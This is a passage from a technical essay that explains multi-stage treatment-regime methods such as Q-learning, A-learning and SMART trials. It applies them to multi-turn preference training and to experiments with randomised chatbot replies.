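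Even the best regime from a perfect SMART may do worse than a good doctor, who may notice things about a patient that the trial did not record and choose better as a result. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, therefore propose regimes that follow the doctor's choices until switching to the learned rule becomes more beneficial. They discuss BEST, a trial that randomised 630 people with chronic back pain to a drug or enhanced self-care, and three months later to exercise with manual therapy or a psychological therapy. The learned rule's disadvantage is smaller in a text conversation, where a person replying would see the same messages as the model.

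### Learning a regime backwards

*Q-learning* starts with the last stage. With two stages, define

$$Q_2(h_2,a_2)=\mathbb E[Y\mid H_2=h_2,A_2=a_2],\qquad Q_1(h_1,a_1)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a}Q_2(H_2,a)\,\Big|\,H_1=h_1,A_1=a_1\Big].$$

The method has three steps:

1. Regress the final outcome on the history and the second treatment.
2. Replace each patient's outcome with the prediction under the best second treatment. This is the *pseudo-outcome*.
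3. Regress the pseudo-outcome on the initial characteristics and the first treatment, and choose the first treatment with the highest prediction.

In the drug trial, the pseudo-outcome is 1 for patients whom the first drug cured, 0.3 for those who started on A and were not cured, and 0.6 for those who started on B and were not cured. It averages 0.65 for all patients who started on A and 0.76 for all who started on B, so Q-learning correctly starts with B.

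Q-learning needs a correct model of the expected outcome at every stage. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) explains why this is hard even when the last stage is simple. Suppose the second treatment's benefit equals a blood measurement $L_2$, so the best choice gains $\max(L_2,0)$. If $L_2$ is an earlier measurement $L_1$ plus standard normal noise, the expected gain is 0.01 at $L_1=-2$, 0.40 at $L_1=0$ and 2.01 at $L_1=2$. A straight line fits these values badly, even though the second-stage model is exactly linear.

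*A-learning*, short for advantage learning, models only what the decision depends on. With treatment coded as 1 or 0, it splits the expected outcome into

$$Q_t(h_t,a_t)=a_t\,C_t(h_t)+m_t(h_t),$$

where $C_t$ is the effect of treatment and $m_t$ is the expected outcome without it. The model for $C_t$ must be right at every stage. It is then enough for either the propensities or the model for $m_t$ to be right. In a SMART where patients take their assigned treatments, the propensities are known.

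The pseudo-outcome in A-learning is the patient's actual outcome plus the estimated loss from any wrong treatment. In Wang and Tom's simulated data on 500 patients, one patient had an outcome of 898.4 after treatment at both stages. According to the fitted model, the second treatment was right but the first had lowered the outcome by an estimated 62.4 points, so the pseudo-outcome is 960.8. A-learning came closer than Q-learning to the true rules. Its rule for the second stage was to treat patients whose measurement was below 353, while Q-learning's cut-off was 312. For the first stage, the cut-offs were 269 for A-learning and 204 for Q-learning.

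*Backward outcome-weighted learning* extends OWL, with its hinge loss, to several stages. It needs no outcome model, but the propensities must be right. At the last stage it is ordinary OWL. At the first of two stages, the weight of patient $i$ is

$$\frac{Y_i\,\mathbf 1\{A_{i,2}=\hat\pi_2(H_{i,2})\}}{e_1(A_{i,1}\mid H_{i,1})\,e_2(A_{i,2}\mid H_{i,2})},$$

so only patients whose second treatment matched the learned rule count. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients in the drug trial start on B. It cures 200 of them, who have a weight of 2 because the trial randomised them only once. Of the other 300, 150 get C, which cures 90, each with a weight of 4. The estimated cure rate is $(200\times2+90\times4)/1000$, or 76%. The 150 patients who got D contribute nothing.

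Backward learning can also limit the risk of side effects at each stage, as in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), or maximise a utility based on patients' preferences over several stages, as in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL) to Estimate the Optimal Dynamic* (2026).

### Where backward learning fails

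Optimising one stage at a time can fail to find the best regime if the rules for later stages come from a restricted class. Sakaguchi (2021), in *Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Assignment Rules under Policy Constraints*, gives an example with three stages. A trial treats each person with probability one half at every stage, and a regime must treat everybody or nobody at each stage. The table gives the average outcome for each treatment sequence.

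| First two stages | No treatment at stage 3 | Treatment at stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 |
| First only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 |

Averaged over the histories in the trial, the outcome is 0.35 without the last treatment and 0.25 with it, so backward learning withholds the last treatment. Given that choice, treating at the first two stages is best and gives a welfare of 0.5, but treating at all three stages would give 1. Backward learning goes wrong because it evaluates the last treatment over all the histories in the trial, three quarters of which would not occur under the best regime.

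A last-stage rule that could depend on the history would treat only people who had both earlier treatments, and backward learning would then succeed. When the class excludes such a rule, Sakaguchi recommends optimising all the stages together, which is slower but approaches the best permitted regime whatever the class. Joint optimisation can also handle a budget that covers several stages. In *Robust Learning for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Observational Data* (2024), he adds doubly robust scores to the backward method, which allows regret to shrink at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate even with estimated propensities. The classes for later stages must still contain a rule that makes the best permitted choice for every history.

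The number of stages creates a second problem. With two equally likely options at each of ten stages, only one patient in 1,024 follows a given regime throughout. If $\kappa_t$ is the smallest propensity at stage $t$, $v_t$ the VC dimension of that stage's rules and only the final outcome counts, Sakaguchi's bound for optimising all stages together is

$$\mathbb E[\text{regret}]\le \frac{C\,M}{\kappa_1\kappa_2\cdots\kappa_T}\sqrt{\frac{v_1+\dots+v_T}{n}}.$$

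The denominator falls by half with each additional stage, for the same reason that the weights of long texts explode.

Nearly tied options cause trouble for a different reason. Suppose two follow-ups both cure 50% of patients, and a trial gives each to 100 people. Each estimated cure rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the higher of the two will average about 52.8%. Q-learning carries this excess back to the first stage, so the preceding drug looks better than it is. The bias shrinks no faster than the standard error, so ordinary confidence intervals stay wrong in large samples. If one follow-up is clearly better, the bias disappears quickly as the sample grows. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* calls such difficulties severe even in very simple cases and cites several papers on them. The bias also grows with the number of options. With 100 follow-ups tied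 at 50% and 100 patients on each, the highest estimate would average about 62.5%.

### Why turns are the stages of a conversation

A language model's whole response is better understood as a single treatment than as a series of stages, one per token. The model makes a decision at every token, but each decision only adds that token to the text, and nothing new arrives from outside until the response is complete. The user's next message does add outside information, and it corresponds to a patient's test results between two treatments. It depends on what the model wrote, but its probability can't be calculated from the model.

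Write $h_t$ for the conversation up to the model's turn $t$, and $a_t$ for its reply. Weighting can still estimate a new policy's value without a model of the user, because the probabilities of the user's messages cancel:

$$\frac{P_\pi(\text{conversation})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{conversation})}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

The user's messages do not cancel in DPO. Let $V_t(h_t)$ be the highest expected reward, after the KL penalty, that any policy can achieve from history $h_t$ onwards. Repeating the derivation of DPO over several turns gives the total reward of a conversation as

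$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}+V_1(h_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})-\mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(H_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The term $V_1(h_1)$ cancels when two conversations begin with the same prompt. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much more or less helpful the user's messages were than expected. There is no luck between the tokens of a single response, so the sum is zero and DPO works. The sum is not zero when a conversation has several turns, so adding up DPO's log-ratios over the conversation is no longer exact. Suppose one first reply is better than another by 1 unit of expected reward, and luck adds or subtracts 1 unit in each conversation with equal probability. Raters would prefer the conversation with the better reply 67% of the time instead of 73%. A method that ignores luck would estimate the gap at 0.71 instead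 of 1, however many labels it had.

A language model also uses the same parameters at every turn, so a developer cannot fix the policy for the last turn and then optimise the turn before it separately. *Asymptotic Inference for Multi-Stage Stationary Treatment Policy with Variable Selection* studies similar policies in medicine. These are randomised and apply one decision function at every stage, for example to guide insulin doses from current blood glucose and recent meals. Training a language model on whole conversations resembles Sakaguchi's method of optimising all stages together. His example in which backward optimisation fails is less worrying for a large model that can read the whole conversation than for a fixed setting, such as one response length for every turn.

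### Q-learning with text as the treatment

Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2025), in *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, apply Q-learning from dynamic treatment regimes to rewriting text. Ordinary Q-learning compares every possible action, which is impossible when the actions are texts. They search among numerical representations of text instead:

1. Fine-tune T5, a language model from Google, to repeat its input, so that it can turn a representation back into words.
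2. Train a classifier to predict a good final outcome from the representations of the history and the current text. This classifier is the Q-function.
3. Adjust the current text's representation in small steps that raise the predicted chance of a good outcome.
4. Decode the improved representations, and keep the version that another language model finds most fluent.
5. Pass the improved prediction back to the previous stage as its pseudo-outcome.

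In one case, the method changed "Avoid reaching out for social support" to "Consider reaching out for social support."

The main experiments had two stages and three tasks: making mental-health advice effective, making hateful messages less toxic and making negative Yelp reviews positive. Each task used between 2,500 and 3,600 training sequences. The table gives the share of rewritten texts that a separate classifier labeled as having the desired quality. Prompt-based editing and delete-and-retrieve are existing methods for changing a text's style.

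| Method | Mental-health advice | Hateful messages | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage Q-learning | 41.1% | 52.1% | 77.7% |
| Two-stage, better of two runs | 57.3% | 63.5% | 90.5% |
| One-stage version | 23.7% | 67.3% | 72.9% |
| Prompt-based editing | 23.1% | 55.9% | 74.8% |
| Delete-and-retrieve | 23.3% | 43.9% | 88.0% |

Three graduate students also rated rewrites of 50 Yelp examples for fluency, faithfulness to the original and sentiment. They judged 45.3% of Zhang and colleagues' rewrites successful on all three criteria, compared with 41.0% for prompt-based editing, 26% for delete-and-retrieve and 78% for human rewrites. With only 50 examples, chance could explain the lead over prompt-based editing.

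These experiments show that gradient search can improve short texts, but they hardly test sequential decisions. Zhang and colleagues joined pairs of Yelp reviews by hand, so the first review had no influence on the second. They generated the mental-health advice with ChatGPT because the original messages were not public, and combined effective and ineffective pieces at random. The final outcome was the number of effective pieces. With outcomes like these, the text that looks best immediately is also best overall, which was not true of drug A. The one-stage version even did better on hateful messages, though its texts were arranged differently. The search is also prone to the bias that comes from choosing the highest of many estimates, because it looks for the representation that the classifier scores highest.

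### Labels on replies and labels on conversations

Suppose a user asks a vague question. If the chatbot guesses what the user means, its first reply solves the problem for 50% of users, and a second reply correcting the guess solves it for 30% of the rest, for a total of 65%. If the chatbot asks a clarifying question instead, its first reply solves the problem for no one, but its second solves it for 80%. Raters who see only the first reply and judge whether it solves the problem will prefer the guess.

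Some rating interfaces continue the conversation from whichever reply the rater preferred. The labels then cover several turns, but the rejected reply never gets a continuation, so nobody finds out whether it would have led to a better conversation.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) therefore has raters compare whole conversations. Its method, *multi-turn preference optimization* (MTPO), treats a conversation as a series of decisions with a preference label at the end, and trains the policy on that label. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes other multi-turn methods, including DMPO, which extends DPO to models that carry out tasks in many steps, and multi-turn versions of DPO and of KTO, a related preference-training method.

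Whole-conversation labels reflect the later effects of each turn but do not show which turn caused the outcome. Suppose every conversation in a dataset that opens with a clarifying question ends with a detailed answer, and every one that opens with a guess ends with a brief answer. If 80% of the first kind succeed and 65% of the second, either the question or the detailed answer could explain the whole gap. Reinforcement learning on fresh conversations can eventually separate the two, because the model keeps sampling different combinations. But if every turn receives the same final reward, a good reply in a conversation that later fails is treated as a bad one, and correcting such errors takes many more conversations.

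### Randomising replies at several turns

A SMART for conversations would separate these effects. It could randomise the first reply between a guess and a clarifying question, randomise the second between a brief and a detailed answer, and measure at the end whether the user's problem was solved. It would need real users, because their second message must be a genuine reaction to the first reply.

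A chatbot that samples its replies already randomises them using only the text it has been given, so sequential randomisation holds if the logs contain all of that text, including hidden instructions. Overlap is harder to achieve because almost every reply is unique. Developers would have to group replies into a few strategies, such as asking or guessing. They could estimate the probability of each strategy by sampling many replies to the same history and counting how many use it, or they could assign strategies directly through instructions to the model.

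Detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in success between two strategies, from a base of about 50%, takes about 1,570 conversations for each strategy. A trial with two options at each of two turns has four possible sequences, so comparing two complete sequences takes about 6,300 conversations in total. With ten turns, it would take 1.6 million.

An analysis that needs less data compares the two options at one turn and averages over what happens at the others. It takes about 3,100 conversations, however many turns there are. But the same kind of analysis wrongly favoured A in the drug trial. It is reliable only if the later replies in the test conversations resemble those the final model will give. Developers could therefore run the trial in rounds, improving the later replies before testing the earlier ones again. They could also reduce the data needed by copying the common SMART design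 and randomising the second reply only when the first has not solved the problem.

Even with randomisation, the experimenter would have to decide what counts as success. A user who leaves after the first reply may have found the answer or given up, whereas a SMART can usually follow up patients who respond to treatment. If the analysis dropped the users who left, those remaining after a guess would differ from those remaining after a clarifying question, and the comparison would no longer be random. The trial would need to measure an outcome for everyone who started, for example with a short survey the next day. Simulated users never leave and cost much less, but an experiment on them identifies only how the simulator responds.
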